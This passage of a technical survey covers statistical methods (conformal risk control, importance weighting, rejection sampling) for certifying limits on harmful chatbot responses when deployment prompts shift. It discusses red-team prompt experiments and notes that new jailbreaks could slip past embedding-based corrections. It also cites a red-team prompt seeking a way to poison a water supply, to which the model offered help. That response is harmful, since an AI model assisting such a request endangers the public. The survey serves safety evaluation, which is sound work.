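The same shares repair the proof of conformal risk control, which broke at one equals sign. Let t′ again be the threshold that an operator would choose if the next prompt's loss curve were visible, but now define it by the weighted average of the n + 1 curves. It still depends only on the contents of the bag. Given the bag, the next prompt's curve is curve i with probability π_i, so

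E[L_{n+1}(t′) | bag] = π₁L₁(t′) + … + π_{n+1}L_{n+1}(t′) ≤ α.

The rest of the proof needs no change. The operator substitutes a loss of 1 for the unseen curve and picks the largest t for which

(w(x₁)L₁(t) + … + w(x_n)L_n(t) + w(x)) / W ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most α, provided that the loss never falls as t rises.

The threshold now depends on the incoming prompt, since w(x) appears in both the numerator and W. Suppose the limit on the mean loss is α = 0.05 and two of the 980 ordinary calibration prompts drew harmful responses. The rule then allows up to four harmful responses among the 20 hostile calibration prompts if the next prompt is ordinary, but only three if it is hostile. A prompt with a ratio above about 53 would exceed the limit even if no calibration prompt drew a harmful response, so the system would have to refuse it.

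### How much twenty hostile prompts can support

Unequal weights waste data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted prompts that would carry about as much information, is

n_eff = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

In the running example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,653, so n_eff is about 377. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this formula on the wing data by running the unweighted method, with no shift, on n_eff randomly chosen points. Its results varied from trial to trial about as much as those of the weighted method on the full set.

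Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that no rule for choosing a threshold can avoid the loss of precision from reweighting. For any rule, there is some distribution of losses for which the true exceedance rate misses its target α by an amount of the order √(α(1 − α)/n_eff). For large samples, the effective sample size n_eff is close to n/E_P[w²], where E_P is the average under P.

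Even the effective sample size of 377 overstates the precision here, because the heavily weighted prompts also have the higher harm rate. If the harm rate is 10% for hostile prompts and 0.2% for the rest, the true harmful share is 2.16%, and the weighted estimate of it has a standard error of about 1.35 percentage points. More than 99% of the estimate's variance comes from the 20 hostile prompts. About 117 unweighted prompts drawn from Q would give the same precision.

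The weight of the incoming prompt causes a separate problem at high quantiles. A hostile incoming prompt carries 10/1,010, or 0.99%, of the total weight, and the method assigns all of that weight a loss of 1. A 99% bound can leave at most 1% of the total weight above it, so only 0.01% is left for calibration prompts. Even one ordinary calibration prompt carries more than that (0.08%), so the bound equals the largest of the 1,000 calibration losses, and one harmful response in the sample makes it 1. If the sample had contained 18 hostile prompts rather than 20, the incoming prompt's share would exceed 1%, and the bound would be 1 even if every calibration response were harmless.

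A bound of 1 is correct in the example, where more than 1% of responses are harmful. If the model instead responded harmfully to only 1% of hostile prompts, 0.36% of all responses would be harmful, which is well below the limit. But the bound for an incoming hostile prompt would still be 1 for about 88% of calibration sets.

Scoring more hostile prompts helps far more than refining the weights. If the operator replaced 80 of the ordinary calibration prompts with hostile ones, the ratios would become 0.89 for ordinary prompts and 2 for hostile ones, n_eff would rise to 900, and an incoming hostile prompt would carry only 0.2% of the total weight.

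### Guarantees that hold with probability 1 − δ

Both weighted guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. In Pournaderi's simulations, the plain weighted quantile let too many losses through for roughly half of the calibration sets, as expected of a method designed to hit the limit on average. Three main methods give a guarantee that holds for all but a share δ of calibration sets.

Rejection sampling, which Park and collaborators introduced for this purpose in 2022, turns the calibration sample into a smaller one that follows Q. It keeps each prompt with probability w(x)/B, where B is an upper bound on the ratio. The kept prompts behave like independent draws from Q, so the operator can apply any ordinary method to them, including the exact binomial test. Zollo and colleagues based their five-step correction for prompts on the same idea. However, only about n/B prompts remain. In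 the running example B is 10, and the procedure keeps all 20 hostile prompts and about 80 of the 980 ordinary ones. These 100 prompts are too few to certify a harmful share of at most 1% with δ = 0.05, because a binomial test needs at least 299 responses even if none are harmful. The operator would need about 3,000 calibration prompts to keep that many.

Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, keep every prompt and multiply its loss by its ratio instead. This works because

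E_P[w(x)L] = E_Q[L],

so any valid p-value for the weighted loss on calibration prompts is also valid for the risk in deployment. The *Learn then Test* procedure then runs as before. However, the weighted loss ranges from 0 to B rather than from 0 to 1 and no longer takes just two values, which rules out the exact binomial test.

The method uses a p-value based on betting. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each prompt that the risk is below α. If the risk is above α, the bets are unfavourable, and the capital reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the operator accepts a setting once the capital reaches 20. In the running example, after dividing the losses and the limit by B, each harmless response multiplies the capital by at most 1.001. A thousand harmless responses therefore bring it to at most 2.7, and reaching 20 takes at least about 3,000.

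Almeida and colleagues also cover risks defined on only a subset of the prompts, such as the error rate among answered questions that Salem and colleagues limited. Before weighting, they assign a loss of α, the risk limit, to every prompt outside that subset. These prompts can't move the average from one side of the limit to the other, so the operator can test the whole sample.

Pournaderi's route keeps the weighted quantile but runs it at a stricter level, 1 − α + γ rather than 1 − α. It drops the incoming prompt's own weight, so that one threshold serves all prompts. To see how large γ must be, let q be the VaR of deployment losses at level 1 − α. If the chosen threshold lets too many losses through, it lies below q, and the calibration losses below q then carry a weighted share of at least 1 − α + γ. Their true share is at most 1 − α. The sample must therefore have overstated one fixed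 quantity by γ, and a standard inequality for averages limits how often that happens. For small α, the required margin is roughly

γ ≈ √(2 ln(1/δ) · αC / n),

where C is the average ratio over the share α of deployment prompts with the largest ratios. In the running example C equals B, because hostile prompts make up 20% of deployment, far more than α = 1%. The margin is then about 0.025. Since it exceeds α, the method certifies nothing, and a sample of about 6,000 prompts would be the minimum for it to do so.

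### Which route is tighter

Pournaderi derives a rough rule for choosing between the inflated weighted quantile and rejection sampling, the two routes he analyses most closely. With δ = 0.05, the inflated weighted quantile should do better when C is below about 0.45B, which means that the largest ratios belong to a group rarer than the limit α. Otherwise, rejection sampling should do better, because its exact binomial test is sharper than a general inequality.

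His simulations are largely consistent with this. He measured the width of prediction intervals; in a chatbot, wider intervals correspond to stricter thresholds and more refusals. The table gives the extra width compared with the plain weighted quantile, for α = δ = 0.05. In the smooth shift, B is about 4.1 and C is about 4.0. In the rare-group shift, a group grows from 0.05% of calibration data to about 1% of deployment data, so B is 21 and C is about 5.2. The clipped versions cap the largest ratios and allow for the resulting bias.

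| Shift and sample size | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling, clipped | Inflated quantile | Inflated quantile, clipped | Importance-weighted learn-then-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, n = 2,000 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Rare group, n = 2,000 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 19.2% | 13.5% | 56.6% |
| Rare group, n = 5,000 | 18.4% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 27.0% |
| Rare group, n = 20,000 | 7.8% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 11.0% |

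Clipped rejection sampling works best with small samples, and the inflated quantile works best with large ones. Clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest intervals on each of four real datasets with strong artificial shifts, where C was about half of B or more.

The last column is not a fair test of Almeida and colleagues' method, because Pournaderi used a different p-value, based on the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities. Almeida and colleagues found the betting p-value less conservative than that one. They also reached the opposite conclusion from Pournaderi about rejection sampling. In a fraud-detection task, they limited the share of legitimate transactions that a model flags to 5%, and treated clients of low, medium and high credit risk in turn as the deployment population. For the high-risk clients, ignoring the shift let the rate reach about twice the limit. Both weighted methods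 met the limit almost everywhere, and importance weighting missed less fraud on average than rejection sampling in all three groups. Nobody has yet compared the betting version with the inflated quantile, so the table does not show which method is best.

Another drawback of rejection sampling is that it depends on random choices, so two analysts with the same data get different thresholds. An auditor may reasonably prefer a method that gives the same threshold every time it is run on the same data. In a simulated rare-group shift with 2,000 calibration points, true coverage also varied almost four times as much from one calibration set to another under unclipped rejection sampling as under the clipped inflated quantile.

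### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

In practice the operator does not know w and has to estimate it from unscored prompts. The usual method is to pool old and new prompts, label each by its origin, and train a classifier to predict the label. If the classifier gives prompt x a probability η(x) of being new, then

w(x) = (n_old / n_new) · η(x) / (1 − η(x)),

where n_old and n_new are the numbers of prompts in the two samples. With 1,000 of each in the running example, the pool contains 20 old and 200 new hostile prompts. An ideal classifier gives a hostile prompt a probability of 200/220, or 0.909, which converts to a ratio of 10.

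The formula is sensitive to small errors in η when η is close to 1. A probability of 0.95 gives a ratio of 19, and 0.99 gives 99, so a classifier can rank prompts almost perfectly and still produce badly wrong weights. *KMM-CP* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the weaknesses of the approach, along with highly variable weights when the two samples barely overlap. When Tibshirani and colleagues used a random forest, about 2% of its estimated probabilities were exactly 1, which would have made the weights infinite. They therefore capped the probabilities at 0.99.

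Kernel mean matching, which *KMM-CP* and Almeida and colleagues both use, does not need a classifier. It weights the old prompts so that their average, in a rich space of features, is as close as possible to the average of the new ones. Its settings still have to be chosen, and Almeida and colleagues allowed weights as large as 10,000. They took the largest estimated weight as B. Pournaderi warns that this maximum is not a certified bound, and if the true B is larger, the guarantee may fail. Raising B reduces that risk, but the betting method became steadily more conservative as Almeida and colleagues multiplied their estimate by factors up to 3.

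For text, the classifier usually works on embeddings, which are vectors that a language model computes so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) consider estimating the ratio on raw text infeasible because the space of possible prompts is too large. Embeddings are more manageable, but they typically have between 384 and 1,024 dimensions, far more than the five in the wing data.

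Using embeddings rather than prompts in the ratio also adds the assumption that the loss for a given embedding stays the same between calibration and deployment. A new jailbreak that resembles an old one but works better would break this assumption, as it would for any coarser description of prompts. This can happen with embeddings because they capture meaning, and a jailbreak may work for reasons that have little to do with meaning.

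### Clipping trades variance for bias

Clipping replaces every ratio above some level c with c. If the operator in the running example clips at 5, the effective sample size rises from 377 to about 702. But the weighted sample then represents a population with 11% hostile prompts instead of 20%, and the expected estimate of the harmful share falls from 2.16% to 1.29%.

The bias in this example is dangerous because it makes the estimated risk too low. Clipping lowers the weight of prompts that have become much more common, and in harm control those may well be the hostile ones. To keep the certificate valid, Pournaderi subtracts from α the total variation distance between the true and clipped populations, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. Here the distance is 0.089, which is larger than the α of 0.01, so the method cannot certify anything.

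The same correction lowers the effective limit only a little when the shifted group is small compared with α. In the rare-group shift, clipping at 1 lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.04 and reduces the largest ratio from 21 to about 1.01. This is why clipping helped rejection sampling so much with 2,000 points. The operator can choose the clipping level before looking at any scores, so the choice does not compromise the guarantee.

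### When the estimated ratio is wrong

If the operator uses an estimate ŵ instead of w, the method controls risk for a population that does not quite exist, in which the mix of prompts follows ŵ. Pournaderi cites a result of Lei and Candès that limits the damage. The probability in the weighted theorem falls by at most

½ E_P|ŵ(x) − w(x)|.

Suppose an operator uses a classifier to estimate that 15% of deployment prompts are hostile, but the true share is 20%. The formula gives 0.05, so a 99% guarantee drops to 94%. The actual effect in the running example is much smaller, because the estimated harmful share is 1.67% instead of 2.16%. That error of about half a percentage point still matters when the limit is 1%.

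The formula is pessimistic because it counts every error in the weights, including errors unrelated to the loss, which don't affect the risk estimate. If a classifier overweights cooking questions and underweights travel questions, but the model is equally safe on both, the estimate doesn't change. Pournaderi measured this in a five-variable simulation. With ratios from logistic regression, the total variation distance between the true and estimated populations was 0.02 to 0.06, but the distributions of scores differed by only 0.002 to 0.005. A cruder kernel method gave a distance of 0.19 and also distorted the scores very little. But it couldn't be used for a certificate, because its largest estimated ratio was about 36, compared with a true maximum of about 4, which pushed the margin γ above α.

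Operators should not count on the same luck with harm, because hostile prompts are rare in calibration, their ratios are the hardest to estimate, and their responses account for most of the loss. Operators also cannot measure the remaining error, because that would require harm scores for deployment prompts.

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) offers some theoretical support for logistic regression. The estimated ratio is exactly right for some pair of distributions, each close in total variation distance to its true counterpart, and it can serve as a weight after clipping. Pournaderi's results also require the estimate to be independent of the scored calibration prompts. An operator can arrange this by training the classifier on other prompts from the same period, which don't need scores. If the operator can instead bound each ratio above and below, an exact guarantee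 is possible without a point estimate.

Almeida and colleagues also tested weighting on data that break the covariate-shift assumption. They used DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other images, where the same features imply different labels in different styles. For four of the six styles, weighting lowered the error rate but left it above the 10% limit. Importance weighting produced smaller prediction sets than rejection sampling, and they note that smaller sets can make violations of the limit worse when the assumption fails.

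### Applications to language models

Researchers have mostly applied these methods to factual accuracy rather than harm. This work began with *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), which introduced filtering claims by a calibrated threshold. According to its limitations section, the guarantee may fail if the input distribution changes drastically.

*CoFact* estimates the density ratio online, updating it as new prompts arrive and reweighting the old calibration data to match the current mix. The operator therefore doesn't have to assume that calibration and deployment prompts are exchangeable. This suits the gradual drift seen in chat logs, where a ratio estimated once would soon be out of date. But the method doesn't change the old scores, so it corrects only for changes in the mix of prompts. The paper's title originally referred to guarantees under "distribution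 shift", which was later changed to the more accurate "covariate shift".

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) includes a test of reweighting on medical questions. The researchers ranked responses by an automatic factuality score, then put more of the easy questions in the calibration set and more of the hard ones in the test set. Without correction, some groups of questions fell short of the target accuracy and others overshot it. Weights from a small classifier brought the groups closer to the target, and the system kept about as many claims as before. The test favoured this correction because the classifier's inputs included summaries of the factuality scores used to create the shift, whereas an operator handling real traffic is not told which variable has shifted.

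Lin and colleagues go furthest in adapting the weighted quantile to prompts. They embed the scored calibration prompts and a batch of unscored deployment prompts, train a classifier to separate the two sets, and convert the classifier's output to weights. They found that an incoming prompt often had a far larger weight than any calibration prompt, which drove the bound to its worst value. They therefore replace the incoming prompt's weight with a constant λ, by default the largest weight among the calibration prompts.

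Suppose the calibration weights sum to 1,000, the largest is 10, and a strange prompt has a ratio of 1,000. The original method puts half of the total weight on the worst loss, so any high quantile is uninformative. With λ = 10, that fraction falls to about 1%, and the bound depends on the calibration losses again. When λ is at least as large as the biggest calibration weight, Lin and colleagues prove bounds on coverage, the probability that the system's set of candidate answers includes the right one. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the method gave more reliable coverage than standard conformal prediction, especially when the calibration and test subjects differed greatly, and its answer sets were still a useful size.

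This is a sensible compromise for exam questions, because a set that contains every possible answer is useless. It is harder to justify when the goal is to control harm. A very large ratio means that the calibration sample contains almost nothing like the incoming prompt. The original method then effectively refuses, which may be the right response in a safety setting.

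## The covariate-shift correction in Prompt Risk Control

The methods in the previous section bound a mean or a single quantile, which is not enough to bound CVaR. Zollo and colleagues therefore extended the quantile bounds of Snell and colleagues to covariate shift. The same correction applies to measures of how unevenly harm is distributed across users.

The operator starts with n scored calibration prompts from P and a batch of unscored prompts from Q. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants a model to summarise clinical notes. The hospital has older notes from another hospital, with human-written summaries, and recent notes of its own without summaries. The mix of diagnoses may differ between the two sets, for instance because flu is seasonal.

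### The five steps

1. The operator trains a classifier to separate calibration prompts from deployment prompts and uses it to compute an interval from w_lo(x) to w_hi(x) for the density ratio of each prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ_w, every interval contains the true ratio. The midpoint ŵ(x) serves as the estimate.
2. The operator applies rejection sampling with ŵ(x) in place of the true ratio, and B is now an upper bound on the estimates. The remaining prompts, about n/B of them, follow a distribution Q̃ that is close to Q but not identical to it, because the estimates are imperfect.
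3. From the losses of the kept prompts, the operator computes a lower bound F̃_lo(v) on the share of responses under Q̃ with a loss of at most v. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all v at once.
4. Let ε be the width of the widest interval from step 1. If ε is below 1, the operator subtracts ε/(1 − ε) from F̃_lo(v) at every v, which gives a lower bound on the loss distribution under Q.
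5. Inverting this lower bound gives an upper bound on every quantile, and the operator computes the risk from those quantiles as before.

The final bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w. If there are several candidate system prompts, the operator must split δ among them, but not δ_w, because the intervals concern only the users' prompts. Strictly, the kept prompts are independent draws from a fixed Q̃ only if the operator estimates the intervals on separate prompts from the same period.

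The first two steps come from *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021), where the goal was to guarantee that an image classifier's set of candidate labels contains the right one. Steps 3 to 5 are new.

The formula printed for step 4 cannot be right. In the appendix, Zollo and colleagues define the corrected bound as the minimum of F̃_lo(v) − ε/(1 − ε) and 0. That quantity is never above 0, so it would guarantee only that at least 0% of responses have a loss of at most v, and every quantile bound would equal 1. They must mean the maximum, which replaces negative values with 0. This is an interpretation, but the median bound of about 0.015 that they report supports it, because the printed formula could not have produced that value.

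### Why the correction is ε/(1 − ε)

The correction has to cover the largest possible gap between the loss distributions under Q̃ and Q. Fix a loss v. Let S be the average of ŵ over all prompts from P, and let A be the same average when prompts with a loss above v count as zero. The share of responses under Q̃ with a loss of at most v is then A/S. With the true ratios, the corresponding averages are 1 and F_Q(v), which we can shorten to F. The gap is

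A/S − F = [(A − F)(1 − F) − F((S − A) − (1 − F))] / S.

A − F is the total error in the weights of prompts with a loss of at most v, and (S − A) − (1 − F) is the total error in the weights of the other prompts. No single weight is wrong by more than ε, so neither total exceeds ε. The formula multiplies them by 1 − F and F, which add up to 1, so the numerator is at most ε. The denominator S is at least 1 − ε, again because no single weight is wrong by more than ε. The gap is therefore at most ε/(1 − ε).

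This correction is about twice as large as it needs to be. Since ŵ is the midpoint of its interval, it is within ε/2 of the true ratio. The same argument with ε/2 in place of ε gives a correction of ε/(2 − ε). For ε = 0.10, the correction falls from 0.111 to 0.053.

Even then, ε is hard to make small, because it is the absolute width of the widest interval, and large ratios tend to have wide intervals. Suppose the operator in the running example has 1,000 prompts from each source and sorts them perfectly into ordinary and hostile. The true ratio for hostile prompts is 10, but with δ_w = 0.05 its interval runs from about 5 to 20. That makes ε about 15, and step 4 requires it to be below 1. The operator would need roughly 160,000 prompts from each source to meet that requirement.

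The same uncertainty reduces the number of calibration prompts that rejection sampling keeps. Park and colleagues set B to the largest upper endpoint of any interval, which is about 20 here instead of 10. Rejection sampling then keeps about 50 prompts, half as many as with known ratios.

### What the smoothness assumption requires

To obtain the intervals, the operator sorts prompts into K bins by the classifier's rough estimate of the ratio, then counts the calibration and deployment prompts in each bin. Exact binomial intervals computed from these counts give limits p_lo and p_hi on the bin's true share of P, and q_lo and q_hi on its share of Q. If every prompt in the bin had the same density ratio, that ratio would lie between q_lo/p_hi and q_hi/p_lo.

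The ratio may vary within a bin, so Park and colleagues add a smoothness assumption, which says that neither density changes much inside a bin. Take any prompt x and imagine that the whole bin had the same density as x. Under the assumption, the bin's probability would change by at most a constant E, for P as well as for Q. This gives

(q_lo − E) / (p_hi + E) ≤ w(x) ≤ (q_hi + E) / (p_lo − E).

If the densities are smooth, small enough bins satisfy the assumption. But Park and colleagues point out that the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Text embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and splitting each of just 100 dimensions in two would produce about 10³⁰ bins. Sorting by the estimated ratio avoids this, but they describe it as a heuristic and say there is no systematic way to choose E or K.

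Zollo and colleagues chose K = 5 and E = 0.00001. For a bin that holds a fifth of the calibration prompts, this E means the density at each prompt is within 0.005% of the bin's average. No realistic collection of prompts is so uniform, since some questions are far more common than others. This E also makes almost no difference to the intervals. Setting it to 0.001, as Park and colleagues did in their experiments, would widen the interval for such a bin by only about 0.02 if the bin's ratio were 1.

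However, the intervals can be valid even if the smoothness assumption is false. They only need the density ratio to be constant within each bin, so the densities can vary as long as they vary together. The risk bound can hold even if the ratio varies within bins. With five bins, the correction treats prompts as five types and changes their proportions. This works if deployment prompts of each type have the same distribution of losses as calibration prompts of that type, but fails if the new jailbreaks in a bin work better than the old ones. Counting more prompts would not reveal this error, because it narrows the intervals for the bins without measuring differences within them.

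Experiments on images suggest that the intervals help when the binning works. Park and colleagues calibrated on all six DomainNet styles together and used each style in turn as the deployment data, with a 10% limit on the error rate. When they treated the ratio of counts in each bin as exact, the average error rate was between 10.3% and 10.7% for three of the styles. With intervals, it was between 6% and 8% for all six, but the sets of candidate labels were larger. For infographics, the hardest style, the average set contained 216 of the 345 possible labels, compared with 177 when they ignored the uncertainty.

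### The red-team experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested the correction on red-team prompts, which people write to elicit harmful responses from a model. The calibration data were 40,000 scored prompts from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset. The deployment data were 38,961 prompts from Anthropic's published red-team collection, which the algorithm received without scores. They used about 10% of the data (8,000 prompts) to train the classifier, a small neural network that took text embeddings as input.

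The experiment used the same model (Flan-T5-XXL) and scorer (Detoxify) as the earlier chatbot experiment, with one system prompt fixed in advance. It aimed to bound the median toxicity of responses to red-team prompts. Both δ and δ_w were 0.05, so the corrected bound holds with probability at least 90%. Step 3 used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, which allows the same sampling margin at every quantile.

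| Quantity | Median toxicity |
|---|---|
| Naive bound, from calibration data without correction | 0.00078 |
| Corrected bound | 0.01541 |
| Observed on held-out red-team prompts | 0.00083 |

The naive bound failed and the corrected one held, as the theory predicts. But the naive bound failed by only about 6%, while the corrected bound was about 19 times the observed median. An operator who required a median of at most 0.01 would have correctly accepted the system using the naive bound and wrongly rejected it using the corrected one. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected bound isn't very tight, but argue that it can still certify a low limit such as 0.025. They report a single comparison, which cannot show how often the bound would hold.

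The shift in losses was small partly because the calibration data already contained hostile requests, such as the question about sabotaging a roller coaster. The scorer probably also mattered. Detoxify rated only the response, on six kinds of toxic language such as threats and insults, and the loss was the highest of the six scores. One red-team prompt in the appendix asks for the best way to poison a large water supply. The model's response, an offer to help and a question about what kind of poisoning the user has in mind, is dangerous but polite, so a scorer of toxic language would probably rate it as harmless. Scoring each response in the context of its prompt might have shown a much larger difference between the two datasets.

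The median is also a weak measure of harm, because a median of 0.00083 is compatible with 49% of responses scoring above 0.9. In the earlier experiment, the same researchers limited the loss at the 92.5% quantile, which is much closer to what a chatbot operator would care about.

A simpler way to get a bound in this setting is to generate responses to the red-team prompts, which the operator already has, and score them directly with Detoxify, which is automatic. With about 35,000 scored responses, the sampling margin of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound would be less than 0.007. The bound on the median would then be the loss at roughly the 50.7% quantile of the red-team responses, with no correction for shift. Zollo and colleagues say scores might be missing because human annotation is expensive and because some prompts may be too objectionable to show to annotators. The expense is a good reason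 to use the correction when the loss depends on human ratings. Objectionable content is a weaker reason in harm control, because an operator who refuses to examine the worst prompts has to infer their harm from milder ones.

### Why the tail is harder

The experiment probably could not have bounded the 92.5% quantile. A share of responses can't exceed 1, so after step 4 the lower bound on the loss distribution can't exceed 1 − ε/(1 − ε). A VaR bound at level β is the loss at which the lower bound reaches β. If it never gets that high, the only valid answer is the maximum loss of 1. A useful bound therefore requires

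ε/(1 − ε) < 1 − β.

At β = 0.925 the correction must be below 0.075, so ε must be below about 0.07. Allowing for sampling error in step 3 lowers the limit further.

Zollo and colleagues do not report ε, but we can estimate it from their settings. We assume that about 36,000 calibration prompts and 35,000 red-team prompts remained after they trained the classifier, and that each of the five bins held a fifth of the calibration prompts, as in Park and colleagues' method. Even if the two datasets had been identical, each bin's interval would have run from about 0.95 to 1.06. That gives an ε of about 0.11 and a correction of about 0.12, which is already too large for β = 0.925. A strong shift could have raised ε to about 0.29 and the correction to about 0.41.

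This also explains most of the looseness of the median bound. With ratios no larger than about 5, rejection sampling would have kept roughly 7,000 prompts or more, so the sampling margin was at most about 0.015. The correction for uncertain ratios was at least eight times as large. The reported bound of 0.01541 is therefore the resampled loss at about the 63% quantile or higher, which can be many times the median in a distribution with a long upper tail.

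The next table shows how quickly the requirement tightens. It assumes five equal bins, no shift and δ_w = 0.05, and it ignores sampling error in step 3. Any shift that makes some group of prompts more common would increase the numbers.

| VaR level β | ε must be below | Prompts needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | about 3,800 |
| 0.8 | 0.167 | about 15,000 |
| 0.925 | 0.070 | about 87,000 |
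| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 4.3 million |

The sharper correction ε/(2 − ε) would double each limit on ε and cut the required number of prompts to about a quarter. At β = 0.925, it would require about 22,000 prompts, fewer than the red-team experiment had. But the experiment would still have had too few if red-team prompts had been more than about 1.4 times as common as calibration prompts in any bin, which is likely for two datasets collected for different purposes.

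The correction weakens the CVaR bound in a similar way. It assigns a loss of 1 to every quantile above 1 − ε/(1 − ε). With a correction of 0.12 and β = 0.8, these quantiles make up about 60% of the worst fifth of responses, so the CVaR bound is at least 0.6 even if every scored response was harmless.

A shift in prompts is also likely to do the most damage in the tail. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) includes a test on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of text openings for a model to continue. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continued 4,000 of them, and a toxicity classifier scored the results. Only 4.1% of continuations scored above 0.5, and most of those followed openings that were themselves toxic. The 90% quantile of the scores was 0.004 for the least toxic quarter of openings and 0.583, nearly 150 times as large, for the most toxic quarter. Current chatbots have had safety training that GPT-2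 lacked, so the gap may be a different size for them. Still, a change in the share of toxic openings could move this quantile across most of the range between the two values, and the experiment on red-team medians could not have detected such a change in the tail.

### Tighter use of the same intervals

Much of the difficulty with tails comes from subtracting the same amount at every quantile. In the identical-datasets calculation, each ratio was uncertain by about 5%. If 5% of the weighted calibration responses have a loss above v, a 5% error in the weights can hardly raise that share to 17%. Yet step 4 adds 12 percentage points however small the tail is.

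Park and colleagues had instead handled the uncertainty by finding, for a given threshold, the weights within the intervals that make the estimated error rate highest. They give each calibration example the upper end of its interval if the classifier's label set misses the right answer, and the lower end if it doesn't. An operator can do the same for a VaR limit by counting a response as an error when its loss exceeds the limit.

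Pournaderi applies the same idea to the weighted quantile. Let H be the total of w_hi(x) over prompts with a loss above v, and let G be the total of w_lo(x) over the rest. The estimated share above v is then

H / (H + G).

With intervals from 0.95 to 1.06 and 5% of calibration losses above v, the estimate is about 5.5%. If no calibration loss exceeds v, the estimate is 0, so it no longer has a minimum that depends on ε.

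In the running example, suppose two hostile and two ordinary calibration prompts drew harmful responses. With the true ratios, the estimated harmful share is 2.16%. With an interval from 5 to 20 for hostile prompts and a much narrower one for ordinary prompts, the worst case is about 4.7%. The operator still has to add a sampling margin, which is large with only 20 hostile prompts, as the previous section showed. But with intervals, uncertainty in the ratios does not by itself prevent a bound, whereas the five-step algorithm stops at step 4 because ε is about 15.

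Pournaderi also proves that the extra caution depends on the average width of the intervals, not the widest one. This helps when a single rare group has a very uncertain ratio. The sampling margin still grows with the largest upper limit.

These alternatives cover one quantile at a time. For CVaR, an operator could bound the share of responses above each of ten loss levels, with a failure probability of δ/10 for each, and combine the results into a staircase-shaped bound on the loss distribution. This would be coarser than a continuous bound but would avoid the uniform subtraction. The five-step algorithm is simpler because it uses one correction for every risk measure, but that correction loosens the bound most in the tail, so there is little reason to prefer it for a VaR limit on harm.

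### Later work on the same problem

Few people appear to have used the five-step correction. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) cites *Prompt Risk Control* for choosing safer system prompts without retraining, the part of the framework that assumes no shift. The newer quantile method of Shi and colleagues would be a natural candidate for step 3, but they have not extended it to shifted data.

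Other researchers have improved parts of the procedure. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) derives bounds that hold for most calibration samples when losses are importance-weighted under covariate shift. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also weights the losses and allows them to rise and fall as the system's parameter changes. It leaves open how to obtain a finite-sample guarantee when the operator has to estimate the weights, which is the problem that steps 1 and 4 address. Both papers concern the mean loss. An operator can apply such results to a VaR limit by counting the responses whose loss exceeds it, but the results don't directly bound CVaR.

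In *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) address the weakness in step 1. They say estimating the density ratio may be prohibitively difficult for high-dimensional data such as images, and propose a form of quantile regression instead. Their guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, so it does not replace the 1 − δ guarantee that Zollo and colleagues wanted.

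### Red-team prompts as a stand-in for attackers

All of these methods need unscored prompts from the deployment distribution. For new users or topics, the operator can collect them from recent logs. Zollo and colleagues concede that the operator is unlikely to be able to get such prompts for attackers, because a distribution that is easy to anticipate would not be truly adversarial. They use red-team prompts as a substitute and suggest that the resulting bounds could reassure people that the model has been thoroughly vetted.

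The bound covers only the attacks the red team thought of, in the proportions it wrote them. If red-teamers wrote 1,000 insults and ten requests for help with poisons, the bound applies to a population of attackers who send them in the same ratio. Real attackers may send a different mix, and they may use jailbreaks that did not exist when the operator collected the prompts.

Park and colleagues' image experiments have the same restriction. They altered ImageNet photographs with a standard attack designed to fool a particular classifier, which then mislabelled 99.97% of them. A classifier they had adapted using unlabelled attacked images mislabelled 28%, and its sets of candidate labels met the 10% error limit. But they computed the alterations against the original classifier and did not attack the adapted one, so the attacked images came from a fixed distribution that they could sample in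 advance.

Zollo and colleagues note as a limitation that the unscored prompts must be independent draws from the true deployment distribution. They add that it is unclear how anyone could offer a useful bound if that distribution can shift arbitrarily and no data from it are available.

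## Guarantees over a whole set of possible shifts

An operator who has no sample from Q can specify a set of distributions that might include Q and certify the worst case over that set. The certificate holds for every distribution in the set, so the operator doesn't have to estimate which one will occur. This requires extra caution, and how much depends on the set's shape and size.

### A limit on the density ratio

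The simplest set contains every Q under which no prompt is more than B times as likely as under P. For any loss v,

Q(L > v) = E_P[w(X) · 1{L > v}] ≤ B · P(L > v),

where 1{L > v} equals 1 if the loss exceeds v and 0 otherwise. In the running example, 0.396% of responses are harmful in calibration. With B = 10, at most 3.96% can be harmful after the shift. The true share is 2.16%. The bound is higher because the worst case makes every harmful response ten times as common, including harmful responses to ordinary prompts, which in fact became rarer.

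A VaR limit therefore holds for every Q in the set if the operator certifies it at a stricter level under P. To keep the share of responses above v to at most 1 − β for every Q, the operator certifies that this share is at most (1 − β)/B under P. With β = 0.99 and B = 10, this means certifying VaR at level 0.999 on the calibration distribution.

For the mean loss, consider the weights that make the average as large as possible. They must average 1, and none may exceed B. The best choice gives weight B to the worst 1/B of responses and zero to all others, and the result is the average loss over that worst share. This is CVaR at level 1 − 1/B. Written the other way round,

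CVaR_β(P) = max { E_P[wL] : 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/(1 − β), E_P[w] = 1 }.

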